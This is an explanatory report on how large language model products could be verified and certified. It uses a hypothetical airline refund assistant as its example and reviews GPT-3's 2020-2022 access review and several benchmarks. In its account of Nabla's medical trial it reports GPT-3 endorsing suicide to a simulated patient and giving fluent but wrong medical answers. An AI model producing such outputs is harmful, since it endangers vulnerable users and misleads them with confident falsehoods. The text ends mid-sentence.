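# Verifying and certifying large language models before commercial deployment, and why no mature methods existed in 2021

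## What would a certificate for a language model have to state?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Companies build these models into products that answer customers, summarise records and write software, and sellers want to tell buyers that the products behave reliably. Sellers of lifts and kettles routinely support such claims with a published standard, test results and a certificate from an outside body. When OpenAI began selling access to its model GPT-3 through a restricted beta in 2020, businesses that built on it had almost nothing comparable to show buyers. Understanding why, and how much has changed since, first requires knowing what such a certificate would contain.

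### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The user supplies the starting text, called the prompt. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, uses the example "so long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. After "all", the token "the" has probability 0.77, so the probability that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer this way gives the probability of the whole answer.

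The model computes the probabilities using its weights, which are numbers that a training process sets automatically. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and no engineer can tell by reading them what the model will write about refunds.

Because the program draws tokens at random, one prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Answers can differ even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reported sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight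 as "New York City".

The answers differed because a server processes many requests together, and the number of requests in a group changes the order in which the hardware adds up its rounded numbers. This creates tiny differences that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts differ from then on. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that group size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new arithmetic was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

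Most businesses buy access to a model through an application programming interface (API) rather than holding a copy. The customer's software sends a prompt over the internet to the vendor's machines and receives text back. This lets a small firm use a model that it could not afford to run. However, the firm can examine the model only by sending prompts, and the vendor can change the model on its own machines.

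### An airline's assistant, and the words for checking it

Suppose that an airline buys access in this way and builds a customer assistant for its website. The airline refunds any ticket in full within 24 hours of booking. After that, it refunds only the airport taxes on its cheapest fares. Passengers who want the bereavement discount must apply before travelling. The assistant must not misstate these rules. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list among recent failures *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

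The airline's staff need a specification, a precise statement of what the assistant must and must not do. "Never tell a passenger that a refund is due when the published rules give none, or the reverse" is closer to one than the vague "Be accurate about refunds", because somebody could check an answer against it. The procedure for checking is called the oracle. It may be a rule that a computer applies, a classifier (a second program that sorts answers into right and wrong), or a human judge who consults the published refund rules.

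Testing means running the assistant on chosen inputs by a fixed, repeatable procedure and applying the oracle to the outputs. Verification is the broader task of checking, by tests or by proof, that the assistant meets its specification. It is called formal verification when a mathematical proof covers every case in a defined set. Validation checks that the specification and the product suit the people who use them. An assistant could state every rule correctly and still fail validation if passengers need somebody to process the refund. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), and adds that validating a system, unlike verifying it against a written specification, requires knowing who will use it and for what.

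Other sources use these terms more loosely. Foretellix's *GPT-3 and verification* (2020), a post on a blog mostly about verifying self-driving vehicles, uses "verification" for the whole search for a system's limits, including validation. The definitions are still unsettled at NIST, which published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August 2026 and invited comments on how to define these terms.

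In certification, a body independent of the maker confirms that a product meets a published standard. For a bicycle helmet, the standard specifies how a laboratory must drop the helmet, onto what kind of surface, and how hard a jolt the dummy head inside may receive. The independent body checks samples and certifies that model of helmet. Buyers do not have to rely on the maker's opinion of its own product, and they can look up what the certificate covers, which is a fall from a bicycle but not a collision with a lorry.

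Finally, assurance is the whole body of evidence and argument that justifies confidence in a system. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. Assurance therefore always concerns a particular claim, and "our assistant is reliable" is too vague to be one.

### Turning "reliable" into a claim

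A claim, in the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, is a true-or-false statement. It sets limits on the value of some clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. A product with a language model inside calls for a little more detail. The claim has to name the oracle, since two oracles can judge the same answer differently. And "conditions" covers two separate matters, the uses that people make of the product and the exact configuration that serves them. That makes seven parts, which the airline might fill in like this:

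| Part of the claim | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Property | No answer misstates the refund rules published on 1 December 2026 |
| Oracle | Two trained refund clerks read each conversation; a supervisor settles disagreements |
| Population of uses | Conversations about refunds, in English, that passengers start on the airline's website |
| Maximum failure rate | 1 conversation in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |
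| Version and settings | A named and dated version of the model, its temperature, the airline's own prompt, and the refund pages that the assistant consults |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2027, ending early if the rules or the configuration change |

An outsider could find this claim to be false. Strike out any row and that becomes difficult or impossible.

If the airline doesn't state which property it is promising, it could be promising almost anything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use twelve metrics to measure the reliability of agents, which are models that act through software tools. One metric scores how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task, using the formula (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time. An assistant that gave every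 passenger the same wrong deadline would therefore be perfectly consistent, and its vendor could truthfully say so. The metric is sound because it is meant to measure repeatability separately from accuracy, but a seller who says only "reliable" could mean either.

Without an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether each answer is correct, the measured failure rate depends on who reads the answers. Suppose an airline's assistant writes that passengers can usually get their money back if they cancel quickly. Strict and lenient readers would disagree about whether this answer is acceptable. In *BEAVER*, a paper on verifying language models, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a property such as harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation must use a workable stand-in, and the guarantee holds only relative to that stand-in.

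Oracles also make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used the τ-bench benchmark, in which agents deal with simulated customers who want refunds or changed bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound tasks. For a claim as strict as the airline's, even a small error rate in the oracle makes the measurement unreliable. If the clerks wrongly mark one good conversation in a hundred as a failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent will appear to have one of about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all the failures they record will be their own errors.

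The failure rate is an average over uses, so it is meaningless unless those uses are specified. Suppose the assistant errs in 0.1 per cent of conversations about simple cancellations and 5 per cent of those about journeys broken off halfway. In a quiet month, one conversation in ten is of the harder kind, and the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5, or 0.59 per cent. If a storm strands several thousand people and that share rises to four in ten, the rate becomes 2.06 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the assistant has not changed. Wording also matters. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased their tasks without changing the meaning, some models coped much worse than others. The questions that the airline's engineers type during a test are a different population from those that tired passengers ask at a gate.

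If the claim sets no maximum rate, it amounts to "never" or "rarely". Ordinary testing cannot support "never", because a model that picks tokens by chance gives some probability to almost any text, including wrong answers. "Rarely" is too vague for any result to contradict. The right limit depends on whether someone reviews the output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant for a person who reviews its work, but still be unacceptable on its own. The airline's case is of the second kind, because nobody reviews the answers before the passenger acts on them.

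The certificate needs a confidence figure because the evidence will be a sample. An assistant that fails in one conversation out of a hundred has a better than one in three chance of getting through a hundred test conversations without a failure. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that two runs of the same evaluation can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. Ninety-five per cent confidence means that the method of calculation gives a correct limit for at least 95 samples in 100. Readers can easily mistake this figure for the share of good answers.

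A certificate would also have to state exactly which model and settings were tested. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, reported 157 tests from August 2020. All but nine were run twice, once at temperature zero and once at a looser combination of settings that the colleague who ran them preferred. A failure rate measured at one setting may not hold at the other, so a result that omits the settings cannot be checked. Buyers cannot always control the settings. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, offer no temperature control, so Rabanser and colleagues had to leave those models at the vendors' defaults. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. After any change of prompt, model, tool or workflow, the affected parts need new tests, because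 the old evidence may no longer apply.

A certificate should state how long its claim is valid, because readers may otherwise assume that it lasts. NIST treats evaluation results as time-bound, especially for AI, because the conditions in which a system operates can change. The airline could invalidate its claim by changing its refund rules, even if it left its software unchanged.

### Model, product and organisation

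The claim in the table is about the airline's assistant. A certificate could also cover the model inside the assistant, or the organisation that makes either. In the helmet example, the model corresponds to the foam, the assistant to the finished helmet, and the organisation to the factory.

Wadhwa and colleagues want a certificate for a language model's weights that anyone who adopts the model could recompute. Their program computes limits on the probability that the model's response to a given prompt satisfies an oracle. They leave out guardrails, the components outside a model that check or block its inputs and outputs, because a person who downloads an open-weight model can remove them.

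A certificate for the model could be entirely correct and the product could still mislead people, because the product includes more than the model. Foretellix, writing a few weeks after GPT-3 appeared, described such models as powerful machines that come without a clear specification. Builders of safety-critical systems put conventional software around such a machine to guard it, and then have to verify the whole system. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single component appears to have failed. Similarly, if last year's refund page were still among the documents that the airline's assistant consults, the model would repeat the page accurately and give the passenger the wrong rule.

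A reliable product doesn't imply a reliable model, either. The airline's product may deserve its certificate only because a guardrail catches the wrong deadlines that the model keeps producing. A second company that buys the same model without the guardrail will get those wrong deadlines. The scaffold, the code that links a model to its tools, also makes a difference. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks with only one scaffold, and they warn that another could give a qualitatively different picture.

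Certificates for organisations are based on management-system standards, which cover how a company runs its work, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and what they do when something changes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for AI. An auditor who certifies a company against it examines procedures and records, and does not have to test any of the company's products. Good procedures make good products more likely but do not guarantee them.

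The airline's passengers need a claim about the product, which neither the airline nor the model's vendor can write alone. NIST observes that a model's developer knows the model in depth but is unlikely to learn how resellers and end users use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. The airline can supply the property, the oracle and the population of uses, but only the vendor can say which version of the model is running and whether that version will stay in use.

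## What was checked before businesses could build on GPT-3?

An airline that wanted to build its refund assistant on GPT-3 in 2020 needed OpenAI's permission twice, first to use the model and again before passengers could use the product. Before approving the product, OpenAI's staff reviewed its purpose and safeguards, but they did not require anyone to measure how often it gave wrong answers.

### Access by permission

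OpenAI opened its API on 11 June 2020, announcing a "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on virtually any task in English (OpenAI, 2020). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the API began as a free, two-month private beta. Early users included the search company Algolia, the study-aid company Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit. Others joined a waiting list, which OpenAI kept until November 2021.

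OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it. Sales would help pay for its research, and few firms could afford to run such a large model themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by cutting off a customer's access, but it could not take back a model that others had downloaded. It had already faced that problem with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In *GPT-3*, a column on the language-technology industry, Dale (2020) recounts that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of malicious use and released it that November.

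*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes this way of offering a model as an emerging approach to safe deployment. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the model stays on the developer's own machines. But the approach is meant to prevent dangerous uses, and a customer who obeys every restriction can still receive a wrong answer.

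### The production review

By September 2020 OpenAI had made a "production review" mandatory. Developers with beta access could experiment freely, but they could not put an application into public use until OpenAI approved it. The company published five of the questions that its reviewers considered:

- Does OpenAI currently support this kind of use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
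- How does the developer plan to address potential misuse?
- Who will use it?

OpenAI singled out open-endedness as a key factor, meaning that an application allows "frictionless generation of large amounts of customizable text via arbitrary prompts". One example is a website where anyone can type any instruction and get pages of text back, which a spammer could use as easily as a novelist. An assistant that discusses only refunds is much more constrained.

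The company also listed ways to make a product safer, most of which the airline could have adopted. A clerk could approve each reply before it went out, which engineers call keeping a human in the loop. The airline could also require passengers to log in, have the software decline questions about anything except refunds, cap the length of questions and answers, filter or edit the model's text before showing it, and monitor the conversations for abuse.

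Some of the caps were tight. A developer noted in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Content Completer requirements library*, that the guidelines limited a "content completer", a tool that continues a user's text, to 30 tokens at a time. That is about 120 characters of English, or one short sentence. The same developer had seen a competitor's product write about 100 tokens per click and assumed that OpenAI had granted it an exception. Developers also shared advice. One guide, *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, recommended user accounts, a limit on each user's requests and a filter on what users typed, and added that charging money improved the chances of approval.

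Developers applied by filling in a Pre-Launch Review Request, a form that OpenAI later replaced. They had to submit a video of the application running, at most two minutes for each feature, that showed several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. They also stated the maximum length of inputs and outputs, described their users and listed their safeguards. They could add a few sample prompts, but OpenAI told them that an in-depth analysis was unnecessary. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

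Because the review came at the end, a developer could finish a product and then learn that it was unacceptable. One person wrote in a forum post, *Questions About App Review*, that they were nervous about investing that much work without knowing the outcome.

### Supported, unsupported and high-stakes uses

Developers could reduce this risk by reading OpenAI's use-case guidelines, but Tingiris (2021) warned in the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* that OpenAI still decided every application case by case. OpenAI defined safety broadly, as freedom from conditions that can cause people physical, psychological or social harm. It listed misinformation among the harms, so a false statement about refunds could count as a safety matter.

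Medicine was the clearest example of a use OpenAI discouraged. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, quotes OpenAI's guidelines, which placed healthcare "in the high stakes category" because people rely on medical information for life-or-death decisions. Diagnosing medical or psychiatric conditions was an "unsupported use".

OpenAI also considered chatbots risky, so it limited them to uses with a clear business purpose or value to the user. When a developer complained on the forum that the rules seemed arbitrary, a reply in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, apparently from OpenAI's staff, quoted the company's documentation on risk. A chatbot might wrongly tell somebody with a medical emergency not to seek care, or encourage self-destructive behaviour. If a developer connected the model to machinery, unexpected output could injure people. The guidelines also kept changing.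 The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that the company clarified a ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts in February 2021 and added detailed case-by-case requirements two weeks later.

OpenAI also published a model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and limits, in September 2020. Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI’s GPT Models*, compared it with the earlier card for GPT-2. In the GPT-2 card, OpenAI had listed applications that need factual output, and those that interact directly with people, as unintended uses. The airline's assistant fits both descriptions. In the GPT-3 card, OpenAI extended the intended uses to commercial products and prohibited uses that "cause societal harms", a phrase Xu and Mustafaraj consider vague. The card also outlined a review in several steps, from a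 customer's first access to continued monitoring after launch, and OpenAI relied on this review to screen the much wider range of uses.

The airline would probably have passed. In the same handbook, published by Packt, Tingiris builds a program that answers questions using only a file of answers the developer supplies. He concludes from the guidelines that it is "almost-always approvable" because its scope is narrow and it does not generate open-ended responses.

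Dale disagreed with that kind of judgement. He thought question-answering was "a risk too far" wherever the answer had to be true. GPT-3 often answered correctly, but users who did not already know the answer could not tell when it had. He preferred writing tools such as email drafters, whose users can read the draft and reject it. He proposed as a rule that the more truth mattered in a use, the less suitable GPT-3 was for it.

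The disagreement is partly about which danger to worry about. Narrowing an application to refunds makes it nearly useless to a spammer and removes many chances for the model to invent things. But the model can still pick the wrong passage or misapply it to the passenger's case. Dale's rule covers that danger, but it also excludes products whose error rate might be acceptable if somebody measured it.

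### A review with no failure rate

Reviewers could learn the product's purpose, its users and its limits on length, which would fill in parts of the airline's claim. But OpenAI did not mention a failure rate in its five questions or in the instructions on its form, so reviewers would not learn how many wrong answers to expect in a thousand conversations, or how confident anyone could be in that figure.

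The video was weak evidence on this point. If it showed five questions, an assistant that answers one question in twenty wrongly would still get all five right 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). The developer also chose the questions and could record a second video if the first went badly. A video like this is a reasonable way to check whether an application rejects an obscene request or enforces its length cap, but it provides little evidence about occasional errors.

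In *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), OpenAI wrote that developers had to add safeguards before launch, such as testing, rate limits, user verification and human review. It did not specify how many tests to run or what counted as a pass. Its own staff did some red teaming of applications, deliberately looking for weaknesses, and it offered developers a content filter that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI had set the filter to err on the side of caution, so it flagged more harmless text. A filter of this kind is an oracle for offensive content, so it would have no reason to flag the assistant for politely telling a passenger that the refund deadline was 48 hours when it was 24.

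Some customers measured accuracy. Algolia used GPT-3 in a product that finds answers in a client's documents, and OpenAI reported that tests on 2.1 million news articles had shown "91% precision or better". Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, so at 91 per cent, nine answers in a hundred are wrong, which is 90 times the limit in the airline's claim. The figure comes from a customer success story, in which OpenAI did not say who judged the answers or how. Still, a firm could plainly run such a test in 2021, and OpenAI could have asked applicants for one. OpenAI would have had to decide what figure was good enough without an accepted standard. The results might also have gone out of date quickly, because OpenAI told customers at the launch that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology.

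By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and together generated an average of 4.5 billion words a day. If a typical output was 100 words long, they produced 45 million outputs a day, and a failure rate of one in a thousand would have meant 45,000 failures a day. Reviewers could have read only a small fraction of this text, so OpenAI depended on automated monitoring after launch.

Monitoring caught serious misuse that the earlier checks had not prevented. According to a 2021 report in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system showed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were prompting it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and the game's maker, Latitude, turned on a moderation system. Some players found it so sensitive that the phrase "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. According to Techdirt, Latitude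 and OpenAI agreed in August 2021 on an approach meant to produce fewer false alarms.

OpenAI could also enforce its demands. According to NDTV, the game designer Jason Rohrer ran a GPT-3 service that let people create their own chatbot companions, and one man modelled a chatbot on his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict the service and add an automated monitoring tool. He refused to add the tool and lost access to GPT-3.

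### Nabla's medical trial

In October 2020 the health-technology company Nabla published the results of trying GPT-3 on medical work. A machine-learning engineer (Riera), a cardiovascular doctor (Rousseau) and a product manager (Baudelaire) tested it on diagnosis, which they knew OpenAI did not support, and on five other tasks that they ranked roughly from the least to the most medically sensitive.

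The team first tested GPT-3 on booking appointments. It seemed competent at first, but it offered one patient a 7pm appointment a few messages after the patient had asked for 6pm at the latest. To test it on insurance questions, the team put a four-page table of benefits into the prompt. The table listed what patients had to pay for each examination, including $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI scan. GPT-3 found the price of the X-ray but could not add up the cost of several examinations.

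The insurance result is the most relevant to the airline. The model was given the correct figures, as the airline's assistant would be given the refund rules, and it could look up a single figure. But passengers often ask questions that require combining rules, such as how much they would get back on a cheap ticket they bought yesterday and have already changed once. Limiting an assistant to an approved document does not make it good at combining the rules in it.

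The most alarming reply came in the mental-health conversation, where GPT-3 endorsed suicide when the simulated patient raised the idea. In another exchange, it recommended recycling to relieve stress and gave a convoluted argument for it. Riera and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Eliza, a 1966 chatbot that followed hand-written rules. Eliza understood nothing, but its rules fully controlled its replies, so its makers could be certain that it would say nothing harmful. GPT-3's developers had no comparable list of possible replies to inspect.

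When the team asked GPT-3 to summarize medical documents, it dangerously oversimplified the documents and had trouble connecting causes with consequences. When asked for medical facts, it often gave wrong answers in good English, with no reference that a doctor could check. The team worried that a tired doctor in an emergency department might mistake fluency for accuracy. In one diagnostic case, GPT-3 ignored a little girl's fever, which pointed to an infection of the sinuses near the eyes, and mentioned a rash that she did not have. In another, it missed a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blockage in a lung artery.

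The engineers also varied the wording and the settings. Rephrasing a question could produce a very different answer. At a temperature of 0.9, one input produced two contradictory replies, while at zero a similar input always produced the same straightforward reply. GPT-3 seemed cold and repetitive without the penalties that discourage repeated words and subjects. With them at full strength it seemed friendlier and more empathetic, so a developer could make the assistant sound more caring without making it more accurate.

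The people who ran this trial understood both medicine and the software, and a single reply endorsing suicide is enough to prove that such a reply can occur. But Riera and colleagues described only a handful of conversations for each task, and did not draw them at random from a defined population of patients or count failures over many runs. As a result, readers can't work out from their report whether GPT-3 missed one embolism in two or one in fifty. They judged it too inconsistent for healthcare, where either rate would be disqualifying, but an airline might launch a product built on GPT-3 at one rate and not at the other.

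### Release as a way of learning

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start at once. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with its safeguards, citing models that followed instructions better, a service for more truthful question-answering and the content filter. It also prohibited some material, such as adult content, because its system could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. Another rule forbade users from knowingly generating false or misleading content, so an airline whose assistant misstated the refund rules by accident would not have broken it.

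In AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released*, Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, said the company wanted to release the technology responsibly so that it could learn how people used it. Four months later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that its staff had at first seen GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system" and had therefore filtered toxic material out of the model's training data less aggressively than they otherwise might have.

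OpenAI had also misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3. Its early guidelines and detection systems focused on dangers such as political disinformation, but it later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

OpenAI had based its length caps on the same forecasts. In past influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text an application could produce at once. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot study and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Its staff came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater risk. By then, developers had spent more than a year designing products around the limits.

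These mistakes are the best argument for releasing a model in stages. Tests written in early 2020 would have covered the abuses OpenAI expected, but probably not the advertisements for quack remedies. Starting with few customers limits the damage while a company finds out what it has missed, and a pilot can reveal that a precaution is useless. The drawback is that members of the public encounter the failures first.

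A company that learns this way also learns mainly about the failures it can detect. Spam and racist role-play leave patterns that a classifier or reviewer at OpenAI may notice. But a wrong refund deadline looks like any other sentence, so OpenAI would hear of it only if the passenger complained to the airline and the airline passed the complaint on. OpenAI wrote that it had ended the waiting list after gaining confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse, which is different from confidence that the answers were correct. It published no rate even for misuse. It was still exploring ways to share statistics on incidents, and said that its internal attempts to measure the models' effects "have often raised more questions than answers".

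In June 2022, the vendors OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs issued joint principles for companies that develop or deploy language models. *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022) recommended publishing rules against misuse and enforcing them, possibly through rate limits, filters and approval of applications before launch. To reduce unintentional harm, the three companies called for comprehensive evaluation of models and for documenting known weaknesses, since in some cases prevention could not completely rule out harm. They also urged vendors to disclose what they learned about safety and misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support. The principles contained no maximum failure rate and no test that a product had to pass, and the three companies called them preliminary.

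OpenAI soon dropped the approval step. From 25 October 2022, developers who complied with its policies could launch without waiting for a decision, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. The company said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. Its October 2025 policies still prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law and insurance without human review.

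## What could benchmarks show about reliability in 2021, and what can they show now?

OpenAI's reviewers did not ask applicants for a failure rate, but researchers were already publishing tests that produced a kind of failure rate. Many of these tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In 2021, a benchmark could expose a model's weaknesses and compare it with other models. It could not measure how often the airline's assistant would misstate the refund rules, because the questions did not come from the airline's passengers. Benchmarks in 2026 can also measure whether a model answers correctly every time and whether it answers "I don't know" when it should, but their questions still don't come from the airline's passengers.

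### Three tests from 2020 and 2021

Software engineers often test a program one ability at a time, without looking at its code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language software in *Beyond Accuracy* and called their method CheckList. They used it to test services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for sentiment analysis, which means labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral.

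CheckList has three types of test. In a minimum functionality test, the tester uses simple sentences with known answers. Software can produce hundreds of them from one template, turning "I didn't love the food" into similar complaints about the flight or the service. In an invariance test, the tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as a place name, and checks that the model's label stays the same. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should have a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, which should not make the label more positive.

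All three services failed some very simple tests:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a neutral sentence ("The company is Australian.") | 0.0% failed | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Give the same label after a change of place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Understand a simple negation ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Understand a negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

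Microsoft's developers had already tested their service extensively and fixed many faults that customers had found. They still discovered many new ones in a CheckList session of about five hours.

CheckList does not show how often a system would fail across the uses that the airline's claim covers. Google's service failed on 54.2 per cent of the sentences that one template produced, but nobody knows what share of customers' messages contain such a sentence. Passing is also weak evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a service that passes their simple fairness tests may still be unfair, but too slightly to fail them. The method was also easier to apply to sentiment analysis than it would be to GPT-3. A computer can compare two sentiment labels instantly, but to run an invariance test on a refund assistant, somebody has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

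*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested models that write freely. The researchers collected 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. For each prompt, each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. A commercial classifier called Perspective then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a text as toxic if the estimate was at least 0.5.

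Given 25 tries at each prompt, GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts and 87 per cent of the toxic ones. Banning a list of offensive words on the older GPT-2 only reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 48 to 43 per cent.

These figures show that harmless prompts could lead to toxic text, but they don't give the share of outputs that were toxic. If half the prompts each produced one toxic continuation in 25 and the rest produced none, 2 per cent of all continuations were toxic. If that half produced only toxic text, the share was 50 per cent. A developer needs to know the share because even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably cause serious problems for an application, according to *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model.

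Perspective, the classifier that scored the texts for toxicity, was also unreliable. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts themselves, they agreed with it on 80 per cent. They also cite evidence that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man".

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured whether a model's statements were true, which neither of those tests did. It used 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3 replied that it can help. With the best prompt tested, GPT-3 answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully. One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, 94 per cent of them truthfully.

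TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted the answers that were both true and informative. 21 per cent of GPT-3's answers met both criteria, compared with 87 per cent of the human participant's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family of models, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues argued that this was because larger models are better at imitating text from the web, including its misconceptions. A business therefore could not assume that the next, larger model would make fewer false statements of this kind.

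Lin and colleagues tested many of their candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more. This is a good way to find out whether a weakness exists. But, like CheckList, it does not show how often the weakness would appear in actual use, so the result does not mean that GPT-3 would give false answers to 42 per cent of customers' questions.

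### What OpenAI found wrong with benchmarks

In March 2022, OpenAI listed faults in the academic benchmarks it had used on its own models. Some were too narrow, such as tests that measured only gender bias about occupations. Others were too broad and grouped every kind of offensive text as toxicity. Many ignored who would use the text and for what purpose. Some asked multiple-choice questions, although customers used the models to write. The prompts often differed in style from customers' prompts.

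OpenAI also found that benchmarks missed things that mattered in practice, such as whether a model obeys a safety instruction in its prompt. The airline might instruct its assistant to pass any question about a medical emergency to staff, and none of the three tests above would show whether it does.

OpenAI attributed these faults to academics seldom designing datasets to guide commercial use. The criticism was fair, although a vendor has an interest in playing down tests on which its models do badly. TruthfulQA, for example, has a multiple-choice version on which no model did significantly better than random guessing. A customer can learn little from that result about what the same model would write to a passenger. OpenAI was developing its own toxicity tests and classifiers for prohibited content.

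### Equal averages, unequal failures

An average score alone could mislead the airline, even on a benchmark made entirely of realistic refund questions. Suppose the airline tests two assistants on the same 1,000 questions, and each answers 980 correctly.

The first assistant makes all 20 of its errors on the 500 questions about airport taxes. Each time, it promises the passenger $5 too much, and the airline decides to pay. The second assistant makes all 20 of its errors on the only 40 questions about the bereavement discount. It tells passengers that they can apply after travelling, and each loses a $600 discount.

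Both assistants are 98 per cent accurate, but the first assistant's errors cost $100 in total and the second's cost $12,000. The second also gives a wrong answer to half of the people who ask about bereavement fares. To see these differences, the airline would need the failure rate for each kind of question and an estimate of what each error costs.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in BERT, a research model, which they had trained to label the sentiment of film reviews. On an ordinary test set, it correctly labelled 91.5 per cent of the sentences that contained a negation. It mislabelled 84.8 per cent of their own test sentences that had the negation at the end, like the one about the plane that wasn't awful.

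### Answering correctly every time

An average can also hide that a model answers the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured this inconsistency in 18 current models. The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and others require putting a list in order or following a strict formatting instruction.

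The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details, such as names or the order of clauses. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated the chance that the model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Six correct answers give a score of 1, and five give 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that makes a single mistake in the 24 answers for a family is therefore 95.8 per cent accurate on that family, but scores only 33.3 per cent for consistency. The measure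 is strict by design, and it separates models whose ordinary accuracy looks similar:

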